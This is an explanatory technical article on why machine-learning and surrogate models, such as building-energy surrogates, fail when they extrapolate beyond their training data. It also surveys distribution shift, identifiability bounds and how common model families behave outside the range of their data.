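# Why data-driven models fail outside their training data, and what reliable prediction requires

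## The prediction task and the two conditions

A data-driven model is a function from inputs to outputs that is learned from examples rather than derived from known laws. Such a model can predict a car's air drag from its shape, or the energy a planned building will need from its dimensions and insulation. Many are surrogate models. Engineers fit these to examples from a slow simulation they trust, and the models then approximate its results in a fraction of the time. Any data-driven model can be very accurate on cases like its examples and badly wrong on others, and nothing in its output shows which predictions are wrong. Whether a prediction deserves trust depends on two conditions, one about what the inputs and outputs mean and the other about which values the examples cover.

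Building design offers a convenient example. An architect comparing variants of an office block wants the energy demand of each one within seconds, and simulating every variant takes too long. For this job Geyer, Singh and Chen (2021), in *Explainable AI for engineering design*, trained surrogates on the output of EnergyPlus, a program that simulates the energy use of buildings. They first checked their simulation against a real office building in Munich, where measured heating and cooling came to 43.97 MWh a year and the simulated figure to 43.98. Then they simulated 1,000 imaginary buildings, all of them plain boxes. The boxes were 12 to 30 metres long and wide, with two to five storeys, and the U-values of their walls ran from 0.15 to 0.25. (The U-value is the heat in watts that passes through a square metre of wall for each degree of difference between inside and outside, so a lower value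 means better insulation.)

One of their surrogates is a monolithic parametric model, a single model that represents the whole building with a fixed list of numbers. These include floor area, height, number of floors, the U-values of walls, roof, ground floor and windows, the share of glass in each façade, and compactness, which relates façade area to volume. The output is the annual energy demand, of which heating is the part that matters most for what follows.

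### Fitting and testing

Write $x$ for the list of inputs, $y$ for the output, and $h_\theta$ for a function with adjustable numbers $\theta$. A loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction misses, for instance by the squared difference. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss over the $N$ examples is small:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Geyer and colleagues used a small neural network with one hidden layer for $h_\theta$. They tried sixteen settings of its size and of a penalty on extreme values of $\theta$, and kept the one with the lowest error on the fifth of the data they had left out of the fitting.

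A small loss on the training examples proves little by itself. A flexible enough function can pass through every example and still go wrong between them. The quantity of interest is the expected loss on new cases, which Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, define as the risk. For a model that gives a single answer per input it reads

$$R(h; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\ell\big(h(x),\,h_\star(x)\big)$$

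where $h_\star$ is the true relation and $D$ the distribution from which the new cases come. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so practitioners estimate it from held-out examples, which played no part in training. (If those examples also helped to choose among settings, the estimate comes out slightly too good, and a final test needs fresh ones.)

The estimate holds only for the distribution that supplied the held-out examples. An engineer who sets aside a fifth of the boxes and finds that the surrogate does well on them has learned how it does on boxes. Applying that result to the architect's drawings assumes that the drawings come from the same distribution as the boxes. Netanyahu and colleagues call prediction under this assumption the in-distribution setting, and it is the usual one in experiments and the standard theory of statistical learning. Cases from any other distribution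 are out-of-distribution.

Two summary figures for test error recur in this field. The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, averages the size of each miss as a share of the true value. With $\hat y_i$ for the prediction and $n$ test cases,

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{y_i}\right|$$

The coefficient of determination, R², sets the squared misses against those of a constant prediction equal to the average true value $\bar y$:

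$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect model has an R² of 1, the constant prediction has an R² of 0, and anything worse than the constant has a negative R². Suppose three buildings need 40, 50 and 60 MWh a year and a model predicts 42, 50 and 57. The MAPE is 3.3% and R² is 0.935. If the errors stay the same but the true demands are 48, 50 and 52, the MAPE is still 3.3% but R² drops to −0.63, because the demands now differ so little that predicting their average beats the model. An R² therefore means little without knowing how varied the test cases were. Neither measure shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates, although Geyer and colleagues point out that in many engineering applications an overestimate does much less harm than an underestimate.

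### Support and shift

A distribution describes how often each input occurs, and its support is the set of inputs that can occur. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines a point as belonging to the support if every open region around it, however small, has a probability above zero. Prediction inside the support of the training data is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. Coverage is how densely the training examples fill the region from which the application draws its inputs. A point can lie inside the support and still have no training example near it.

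The support is easy to state for the 1,000 boxes because the researchers chose it. They varied the dimensions, U-values and other design parameters between a set minimum and maximum, in any combination. Data from real buildings have no specified support, and looking at the range of each input separately can be misleading. For example, a city's older offices might have wall U-values of 0.25 and window U-values of 1.0, while its newer ones have 0.15 and 0.7. If an old building gets new wall insulation but keeps its original windows, its wall and window values each occur in the data, but not together. Netanyahu and colleagues treat such "out-of-combination" inputs as a special case of inputs outside the support, and without further assumptions, predicting outcomes for them can be just as hard.

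Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. The joint distribution of inputs and outputs factors as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the relation of output to input $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons of them. The images look different, but the correct labels stay the same. In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an article that is local news for one newspaper and world news for another, so its correct label changes when a classifier trained on one newspaper is used on the other.

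Covariate shift does limited damage as long as the inputs stay inside the support. Suppose no input is more than $\kappa$ times as frequent in use as in training. Since the loss is never negative, the expected loss in use is at most $\kappa$ times the expected loss in training. If five-storey buildings make up 2% of the training distribution and 20% of the architect's work, and nothing else differs, $\kappa$ is 10, so the guarantee is loose. An input outside the support has a training frequency of zero, so no finite $\kappa$ exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

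The two kinds of shift are also hard to tell apart there. Measuring concept shift means comparing the relation in training with the relation in use at each input. Chen and Xia prove that this comparison has no definite value where the supports do not match, because the relation in training is arbitrary at inputs that the training distribution never produces. They compare nearby inputs instead. Anyone who asserts that a shift beyond the support is "only" covariate shift is relying on knowledge from outside the training data, such as physics.

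### The conditions as stated for building design

Geyer and colleagues set two preconditions for using a data-driven model. The structure condition requires the input and output parameters, and their meaning, to be the same in training and prediction. The range condition requires the distribution of the training data to cover the distribution met in prediction. They need both because designers ask about buildings that do not yet exist, and new designs often differ in form from anything in the data. They propose assembling a model for each design from separately trained models of its parts.

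Most of what the two conditions require is not specific to buildings. Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning* describes a common assumption in machine learning that training and future data have the same feature space, meaning the same set of possible inputs, and the same distribution. The conditions for buildings are looser about distribution, since they require the training data to cover the cases in use but not to match their frequencies. The bound above shows why coverage can be enough. The conditions are also stricter in that they explicitly require a parameter to keep its meaning, which the phrase "same feature space" makes easy to overlook.

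The range condition is the simpler one to break. Suppose the architect specifies a wall with a U-value of 0.10, better insulated than any in the data. The list of inputs and their meanings stay the same. With a 20-degree difference between inside and outside, this wall loses 2 watts per square metre, compared with 3 for the best wall among the boxes. Anyone who knows the formula (U-value times area times temperature difference) can work that out. The surrogate has only a curve fitted between 0.15 and 0.25, and it will return a number at 0.10 whether or not the curve is sensible there. This is covariate shift outside the support of the training data.

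The structure condition fails when the design has a feature that the list doesn't include. Geyer and colleagues included a test building with a roof at an intermediate level, where the upper storeys cover only part of the lower ones. For example, a four-storey box measuring 20 by 20 metres, with each storey 3.5 metres high, has 1,600 m² of floor, 1,120 m² of outer wall and a volume of 5,600 m³. A stepped building with two lower storeys of 20 by 30 metres and two upper storeys of 10 by 20, at the same storey height, has the same total floor area, wall area, volume and compactness. But the box has 400 m² of roof, while the stepped building has 600 m², of which 400 m² is halfway up. At a U-value of 0.2 and a temperature difference of 20 degrees, the additional roof loses 800 watts, and the ground floor is larger too.

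If the insulation and other entries also agree, the surrogate gets identical inputs for the two buildings and must predict identical demands. More training on boxes cannot change that. The input list was enough for boxes only because a box's roof area always equals its total floor area divided by its number of floors, so the surrogate could account for roof losses without a roof entry.

Adding an input for intermediate roof area is not enough to fix this. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models of tabular data, calls a change in the set of inputs a feature shift and distinguishes it from distribution shift, in which the set stays the same. It notes that when new inputs appear, a model typically discards them and uses only those it had in training. It treats as established that this generally does not reduce accuracy, and tests only the removal of inputs. That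 is plausible for its example of extra sensors in a forest, where the old sensors are as informative as before, but not for the stepped building, where the ignored quantity was zero throughout training and now matters. Retraining on the same boxes with the new input does not help either. The input is zero in all 1,000 of them, so the structural problem becomes a problem of range.

### Changes that the inputs do not show

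A structural change can also go unnoticed when the input labels stay the same but someone begins to measure one of the inputs differently. For example, "floor area" can be measured with or without the outer walls. The energy-rating guide of SEAI, Ireland's sustainable energy authority, takes floor dimensions between the inner surfaces of the outer walls. The Liechtenstein National Administration's *Energy reference area (EBF)* prescribes a gross measurement from the outer dimensions, including the walls. For a storey 20 by 20 metres on the outside with walls 40 centimetres thick, the Irish rule gives about 369 m² and the Liechtenstein rule 400 m², about 8% more. According to the RICS Property Journal, a committee working on an international standard found that measurements could vary by as much as 24% for offices and 58% for homes, depending on the standard used.

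If the training data used one rule and the architect follows the other, the number entered is wrong for this model. Checking it against the training range will not reveal the error, because it lies well inside that range. This is concept shift. The relation between the demand and the number labelled "floor area" has changed, although the physics of the building has not.

Outputs can change meaning in the same way. "Heating demand" may refer to the heat that the rooms need or to the electricity that a heat pump uses to supply it. If the pump delivers 3.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, supplying 35 MWh of heat takes 10 MWh of electricity. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) classes such cases separately, as "definition-level shifts". Its example is sepsis, for which the official criteria changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction.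 A model trained on records from before the revision still predicts sepsis as defined by the old criteria, although doctors now use the new ones.

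## Why training data alone cannot settle what lies outside them

Simulating more boxes with wall U-values between 0.15 and 0.25 would not make the energy surrogate's prediction for a wall at 0.10 any more trustworthy. We call the region that supplies the training inputs the window. If a function $f$ fits the data and $g$ is any function that equals zero throughout the window, then $f+g$ fits the training points and any held-out points from the window just as well as $f$ does. Outside the window, $g$ can take any value. For example, one curve for heating demand might keep falling in a straight line below 0.15 while another levels off, and both would fit the simulated boxes equally well.

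Ordinary functions can take nearly the same values within the range of the data and very different values outside it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on curves that change course exactly where the data end, which may look contrived.

### Two pairs of ordinary functions

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare the sine with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, the first five terms of the infinite series for the sine:

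$$T_9(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both $2\pi$ and $3\pi$, but the polynomial is about 12 at $2\pi$ and about 796 at $3\pi$.

They trained a neural network with five hidden layers on 128 noise-free points of the sine function in $[-\pi,\pi]$ and tested it on $[\pi,3\pi]$. One version took $x$ itself as input. The other took the pair $(\sin x,\cos x)$, an example of a feature map, which is a fixed transformation of the inputs applied before learning. They measured the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a model that always answers zero scores 100%. Inside the training interval, both versions had an error of 0.3%. Outside it, the error was 155.9% with the raw input and 0.3% with the periodic inputs.

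The periodic version does well because $x$ and $x+2\pi$ give the same pair, so every test point falls among inputs the network has already seen. Its task was also easy, since one of its two inputs was the answer. More importantly, the errors inside the window did not show which version would fail. The periodic inputs would also have been the wrong choice for the polynomial, since the same predictions are off by 99.8% when measured against $T_9$. The raw network did badly either way. After training on points from $T_9$ instead, it was off by 100.5% against $T_9$ and 154.3% against the sine.

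Their second pair is $x^2$ and the exponential $4^{x-1}$. Both equal 1 at $x=1$ and 4 at $x=2$, and they differ by less than 0.27 in between, but at $x=10$ the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. The researchers drew 150 points from $[1,2]$, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and fitted straight lines after taking logarithms. Taking the logarithm of both $x$ and $y$ turns a power law such as $x^2$ into a straight line, while an exponential needs only the logarithm of $y$.

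| Source of the data | Logarithm taken of | Error on [1, 2] | Error against $x^2$ on [2, 10] | Error against the exponential on [2, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | $x$ and $y$ | 1.0% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| $x^2$ | $y$ only | 3.2% | far above 9,999% | 13.5% |
| exponential | $x$ and $y$ | 3.1% | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| exponential | $y$ only | 1.1% | far above 9,999% | 12.8% |

In the second row, a line fitted to data from $x^2$ came within 13.5% of the exponential, almost as close as the line fitted to the exponential's own data. Outside the window, the predictions depended nearly entirely on the choice of logarithms and very little on which function had produced the data.

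But the right choice did fit better inside the window, with an error of about 1% instead of 3%, so these data held some information about which function had produced them. How much information data can hold depends on the noise, the number of points and how far apart the candidate functions are.

### What a test on window data can achieve

Suppose one of two known functions, $P_1$ or $P_2$, produced the data. A test is any procedure that looks at the data and names one of them. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the two functions, the probability that the test names it correctly when it is the true one is no higher than

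$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of data points, all from inside the window, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise in each output. The gap $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference between $P_1$ and $P_2$ over the training distribution. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

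The proof is easiest to follow geometrically, with the $n$ outputs as one point in $n$-dimensional space. The point scatters around one centre if $P_1$ is true and around another if $P_2$ is true. The centres are typically about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ apart. No rule is more accurate than choosing the nearer centre. This rule fails only when the noise towards the other centre exceeds half the distance between them, which happens with probability $1-\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2\sigma)$.

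If the gap is $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the noise is $\sigma=0.1$, the bound with 100 points is $\Phi(0.5)$, about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. With 10,000 points it is $\Phi(5)$, almost exactly 1. More data can therefore separate two functions that differ measurably inside the window. If they agree completely there, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound is $\Phi(0)=0.5$ for every $n$, so no amount of data from the window can help us tell them apart better than a coin toss would.

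The gap between the sine and $T_9$ is 0.0016. With noise of 0.1, a test would need about 42,000 points to distinguish them correctly 95% of the time. The experiment had no noise, however, and the gap between the power law and the exponential is large enough that a test could almost always distinguish them with 150 points. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't constrain anything in these experiments. The raw network's failure on the sine therefore needs a further explanation.

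Part of the explanation is that the bound applies to an easier problem. The test has to distinguish only two possible functions, while a network is selected from all the functions it can represent, and some of these lie much closer to the sine than $T_9$ does. The degree-15 Taylor polynomial stays within a millionth of the sine throughout the window, yet at $3\pi$ it is about −81. Adding more terms can shrink the gap inside the window below any given noise level, but every one of these polynomials still grows without bound outside it.

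The bound also covers cross-validation, which fits a model on part of the data, scores it on the rest and rotates the parts, because all the parts come from the window. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among four sets of inputs for a linear regression, from 200 slightly noisy points of the sine. This selected the correct periodic inputs in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. When they instead scored the candidates on data from just past the edge of the window, they selected the periodic inputs in every trial.

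### Hume and the no-free-lunch theorems

The argument is related to the problem of induction, which David Hume posed in the eighteenth century. Past observations support a prediction only if unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and past observations can't establish that without assuming it. Hume's doubt applies to every unobserved case. The argument about windows holds even if we assume that new cases inside the window will behave like the old ones, because the data still don't settle what happens outside it.

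It is also easy to confuse with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published for learning algorithms in 1996. According to these theorems, if every possible assignment of outputs to inputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected error on unseen inputs. Suppose each of eight possible designs passes or fails an inspection, and the results for six are known. The other two have four possible combinations of results. If all four are equally likely, any method of guessing gets one of the two right on average, because the six known results carry no information about the rest.

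In Wolpert's setting nobody could even interpolate, because extra data give no information about the inputs that remain. Aguilar and colleagues point out that no real learning problem is like this, since similar inputs usually have similar outputs. This assumption removes the no-free-lunch result and makes learning possible inside the window. It does not help to choose between the sine and $T_9$, because both are smooth, but data from outside the window would quickly distinguish them.

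An assumption strong enough to exclude polynomials would leave the sine as the answer. But the choice would then depend on the assumption, and the data in the window cannot show whether that assumption is right.

### The preference for simple functions

A practitioner may object that this argument gives too much weight to mere possibilities. Training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data, rather than picking one at random. This helps to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples can still predict well between those examples. If the world is simple too, the same tendency might help a model predict well outside the range of its data.

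But how simple a function is depends on the terms available. In powers of $x$, the polynomial $T_9$ has five terms and the sine has infinitely many, while in periodic functions the sine has one. Aguilar and colleagues also tested SINDy, a method that searches for a formula with few terms, using powers of $x$ up to the ninth. From points on the sine, it found a five-term polynomial with an error of 0.0% inside the window and far above 9,999% outside. From points on $T_9$, it again found five terms, but the error was 0.0% both inside and outside. The method searched for a formula with few powers of $x$ both times, but the function behind the data had such a formula only in the second case.

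Neural networks have biases of this kind that nobody chose. *Exactness at Inference*, by Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), reviews ReLU networks, whose units output either zero or a linear function. Far from their training data, these networks continue in straight lines. They can therefore learn a linear relation well enough to extend it if the training data are varied enough, but they miss most curved relations. This bias helps with predicting heat loss through a wall, which is proportional to the U-value, but not air drag, which grows roughly with the square of speed. Rocha and colleagues argue that structure people deliberately build into a network also helps only where the designer supplied the right structure.

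The fit inside the window also does not reliably show which preference is right. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on a target that repeats every $2\pi$ in each of two inputs, and gave some of them periodic inputs with a frequency 10% too low. Inside the window, the typical error was 0.004 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the right one, but the runs varied enough that this difference means little. Outside the window, the error was 0.258 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the right one. The wrong frequency was still better than no periodic inputs, which gave 0.554, but a partly correct choice does not always reduce the error. For a target with four interacting inputs, applying the correct transformation to three of them gave an error of 0.535, compared with 0.353 for applying it to none.

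### Extrapolation from a stated assumption

Some statisticians accept that predicting beyond the data requires an assumption, and state theirs openly so that others can judge it. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions in use into three groups. The first fixes the form of the function everywhere, for instance as linear. The second assumes that some property seen in the data, such as periodicity or steady growth, continues beyond them. The third relies on a mechanism, such as a physical law or a causal model.

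Their own proposal belongs to the second group. Its simplest version assumes that the slope of the function outside the data stays between the shallowest and steepest slopes inside them. Suppose a building needs 30 MWh a year with walls at a U-value of 0.15, and that each reduction of 0.01 within the data saves between 0.6 and 1.0 MWh. Demand must then lie between 25 and 27 MWh at a U-value of 0.10, and the range widens to between 20 and 24 MWh at 0.05. If the slope is constant within the data, the two limits coincide and the result is a straight-line extrapolation.

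This gives a range, which holds only if the assumption does. For the sine on $[-\pi,\pi]$, the slope runs from −1 to 1, so the limits at $3\pi$ are about −6.3 and 6.3. The true value of 0 lies between them, but the range is too wide to be of much use. For $T_9$, the data are almost the same, so the limits are too, but the true value is 796, far outside them.

Two functions that agree within the range of the training data can differ outside it, and an assumption helps to the extent that it limits this difference. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) calculate the largest possible difference at a distance $\delta$ from the data. If both functions are linear, they cannot differ at all. If their slopes never exceed $L$ in absolute value, they can differ by up to $2L\delta$. If we know only that they always rise or always fall, the difference has no limit.

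Shen and Meinshausen found a way to extrapolate even in this last case. They assume that the noise $\eta$ is added to the input of the curve $g$, so that $Y=g(X+\eta)$, whereas the usual model adds it to the output, $Y=g(X)+\eta$. Suppose uneven workmanship makes a wall's real U-value differ by up to 0.02 from the recorded one, and heating demand depends on the real one. Then some of the buildings recorded at 0.15 have walls at 0.13. If the buildings are otherwise alike, the lowest heating demands among them show the demand at 0.13, even though no recorded U-value is that low.

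Ordinary regression discards this information because it fits only the average output at each input. Their method, engression, fits the whole distribution of outputs. They prove that ideal data determine the curve up to a distance $\eta_{\max}$ beyond the largest input if the curve is nonlinear and always rises or always falls, and the noise is symmetric and never larger than $\eta_{\max}$. Larger noise therefore lets the method extrapolate further. In the example, a wall at 0.10 would still be too far away. The method also would not help with a simulation that always returns the same demand for the same inputs, because its outputs contain no such scatter.

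In a test on air-quality measurements, models predicted nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons after training only on the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon values. Above that range, the predictions of ordinary regression networks varied widely between training runs. Engression, using the same network designs, stayed accurate for some distance and then drifted moderately.

They also examined what happens when the assumption is false, using a quadratic relation with the noise added afterwards and data at only two input values. Engression then fits roughly a straight line, which is wrong, but its error is bounded at any given distance from the data. Infinitely many quadratics pass through two points, so ordinary regression has no unique solution and its error can be arbitrarily large. The comparison overstates engression's advantage, since few people would fit a quadratic to data at two input values.

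Netanyahu and colleagues instead assume that the output for a new case is the product of two factors, one that depends on a known training case and one that depends on the difference between the two cases. Under this assumption, the error outside the support of the training data has a provable limit if the data contain enough combinations of cases and differences.

Many standard methods make unstated assumptions about the region beyond the data. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of models built from many decision trees, which in effect assume that the function stays constant there.

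## What each kind of model predicts beyond its range

Most standard models, like decision trees and ReLU networks, extrapolate in a characteristic way, which we can usually work out from the model's formula before running any test. Suppose the true relation is $f(x)=x^2$, the training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 3, and the outputs contain little or no noise. At $x=6$ the true value is 36.

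| Model | Prediction at $x=6$ | Behaviour further out |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic polynomial | 36 | grows as $x^2$ |
| Straight line | 16.5 | straight line |
| Nearest neighbour | 9 | constant |
| Decision tree or forest | just under 9 | constant |
| Gaussian process with mean zero | depends on its length scale | returns to 0 |
| ReLU network | just under 27 | straight line |
| Network of sigmoid units | depends on its weights | constant |
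| Network of sine units | depends on its weights | oscillates |

Apart from the straight line, all of these can fit the data between 0 and 3 closely.

### Polynomials

Quadratic regression fits $a+bx+cx^2$. On noise-free data the only perfect fit is $x^2$, so the model correctly predicts 36 at $x=6$. The best straight line through the same data is $3x-1.5$, which predicts 16.5 there.

A form with too many terms can also predict poorly beyond the data, even if it fits well within them. With 100 evenly spaced points and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the quadratic's prediction at 6 has a standard error of about 0.3. A polynomial of degree five includes $x^2$ as a special case, and its standard error is at most about 0.06 between 0 and 3. At 6 it is more than 50, because any error in the coefficient of $x^5$ is multiplied by $6^5$, or 7,776.

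### Nearest neighbours and trees

A nearest-neighbour model returns the output of the closest training input. For every query above 3, that input is 3, so the model predicts 9 at both $x=6$ and $x=6{,}000$.

A regression tree sorts each input through a series of thresholds into a group called a leaf, and returns the average training output in that leaf. All inputs above the last threshold share one leaf, so if that threshold is 2.9 and the leaf's average is 8.7, the tree predicts 8.7 for every input above 2.9. A forest averages many trees, so its predictions cannot exceed the largest output in its training data. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, also predicts a constant beyond the last threshold. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, note that tree predictions outside the training data are also often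 overconfident.

*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) describes a practical case in which the test data included the most stressed day on record. One input reached 15.3 that day, compared with a maximum of 7.5 in the training data. XGBoost was the strongest model for some targets, but its R² on two others was −12.46 and −113.44. The paper recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely, though whether they do better depends on the neural network and on the true relation between inputs and targets.

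### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it with the data. If the starting distribution has a mean of zero, the prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs:

$$m(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are, and the length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly that similarity fades with distance. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. Far from the data, every term in the sum approaches zero, so the prediction does too.

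How soon this happens depends on the length scale $\ell$. For example, if the model is trained on two noise-free points, (2, 4) and (3, 9), then with $\ell=1$ it predicts 0.1 at $x=6$. With $\ell=3$, the prediction continues the upward trend to almost 14 near $x=5$, then falls to 12.4 at $x=6$ and 0.4 at $x=12$.

A longer length scale can therefore help a model make useful predictions farther from its training data. *Nuclear Mass Predictions Using a Neural Network* (2025) used a related method to correct the masses that a physical theory predicts for atomic nuclei. The model was trained on the 1,335 nuclei in a 1983 compilation and tested on nuclei from later compilations. Settings tuned for extrapolation had a longer length scale. With these settings, the error grew only slowly from the nuclei added by 1993 to those added between 2012 and 2020.

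A Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, which grows with distance from the training data until it reaches the starting value $s$. This is an advantage over a tree, but $s$ usually reflects the size of the training outputs, so the uncertainty can be too small. For $x^2$ on [0, 3], the root-mean-square of the outputs is about 4. With $s=4$, the 95% interval far from the data runs from about −8 to 8, which doesn't include the true value of 36 at $x=6$.

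Andonovikj and colleagues fit a Gaussian process in each leaf of a tree. Inside a leaf's training region, the combined model predicts the usual average. As the distance from the region's centre passes a threshold, the prediction shifts smoothly to that of the Gaussian process. On a synthetic rising curve, the ordinary tree's predictions went flat at the edge of the data, while the combined model continued the trend with widening uncertainty.

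### ReLU networks

For a single input, a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes

$$h(x)=b+\sum_j a_j\max(0,\;w_jx+c_j)$$

Each unit switches on or off at one point, $x=-c_j/w_j$, where the slope of $h$ can change. Beyond the last breakpoint, $h$ is a straight line with slope $\sum a_jw_j$ over the units that are on. If there are no breakpoints beyond the data, the network keeps the slope it had at the edge of the data. The slope of $x^2$ at 3 is 6, so the line is roughly $6x-9$, which gives 27 at $x=6$.

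Every ReLU network has a finite number of breakpoints, so it must become linear eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon this happens. Their Theorem 1 covers a network with two layers (one hidden layer and the output) and squared loss in what they call the NTK regime. This means an infinitely wide network that starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by infinitely small steps. Take any direction $v$ from the origin and a point $x_0=tv$ along it. For any $h>0$,

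$$f(x_0+hv)-f(x_0)\;\to\;\beta_v h\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

where $\beta_v$ is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. To bring the slope within $\epsilon$ of $\beta_v$, it is enough to go out to a distance of order $1/\epsilon$.

Real networks are finite, so the researchers also trained many with different depths, widths and learning rates. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, and the R², which here measures how straight the predictions were rather than how accurate, was always above 0.99. The networks could extrapolate linear functions but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root ones. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) later extended the theorem to fully connected networks of any depth.

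More data and more units can shorten the network's last linear piece, but that only brings the prediction at 6 closer to 27. If the last piece meets the curve at $3-d$ and at 3, its slope is $6-d$ and the prediction at 6 is $27-3d$. A piece 0.5 wide gives 25.5, and a piece 0.1 wide gives 26.7.

Rocha and colleagues trained networks of twelve units on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error inside that range from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints in effective use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the breakpoints. Beyond the boundary there are no data to fit, so training does not add a breakpoint there and the outermost piece continues indefinitely.

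The same account explains when a ReLU network extrapolates well. The function $|x|$ consists of two straight lines, and a network trained on an interval around zero extrapolates it with almost no error. This works only if the training data cover every bend in the function. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also made of straight lines, but a network trained on three of the teeth will not produce the other forty-seven.

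Many newer networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth version of it. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but a network fitted to $x^2$ on both sides of zero normally has some units that flatten out on the left and others on the right, so its output grows in both directions. One such network with 64 units, trained between −3 and 3, returned about 1,100 at $x=200$, where the true value is 40,000.

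### Other units and normalisation

Sigmoid and tanh units level off for large inputs, so the prediction of a network built from them tends to a constant. That constant may not be near the last training output, because units that are still rising at the edge of the data keep raising the prediction until they level off. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the function is 9 at both edges of the data.

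Sine units keep oscillating within fixed bounds beyond the training range. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proposed a unit called Snake, which computes $x+\sin^2(\beta x)$. A Snake network trained on a sine curve continued it beyond the data at the right frequency and nearly the right height, while ReLU and tanh networks did not. Snake would be the wrong choice for $x^2$, because a layer of Snake units adds up to a straight line with ripples.

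Snake networks don't always extrapolate well, even on periodic functions. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) found that they often settled on too high a frequency. When the frequency was trainable, they failed to learn even the Snake function itself. Rocha and colleagues report a similar problem with sine units on $\sin(x^2+y^2)$. The sine units fitted the training data far better than ReLU units, but at larger radii their error was between 1.10 and 1.31, for a function whose values stay between −1 and 1.

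In experiments by Xu and colleagues, two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions such as $x^2$ well, but four-layer networks did not. Each additional layer squares again and introduces higher powers, which causes the same problem as the polynomial of degree five. Wu and colleagues proved that a degree-two version of a network that multiplies its layers together can recover a quadratic exactly. Their proof requires training points on both sides of zero, so it doesn't cover data from 0 to 3.

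Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. For a large input $x$, the values $w_jx+c_j$ all grow in proportion to $x$, and the division cancels that growth, leaving a result that depends only on the weights. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps the network's prediction, averaged over random starting weights, within a fixed limit, however far the input is from the training data. Without normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit.

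One study compared ordinary ReLU networks, normalised ones and XGBoost on a dataset of 45,730 protein structures. The models were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms to predict a measure of structural difference. On held-out proteins of similar size, every model had an R² between 0.58 and 0.61. On larger proteins, the normalised networks had an R² of 0.50, the ordinary network 0.31 and XGBoost 0.27. The ordinary network made more extreme predictions, and these were often wrong. Normalisation limits how extreme predictions can become, but this helps only if the true values stay moderate too. When the true function was linear, the normalised networks still levelled off, while the ordinary network correctly continued the line.

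### The drift to a constant

Networks that take images or text often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions tend towards one constant. This is usually close to the best guess that a model could make without seeing the input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{c}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(c,\,y_i)$$

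With squared loss, the constant is the average training output. For $x^2$ on [0, 3], that would be 3. For a classifier, the constant is the share of each class in the training data.

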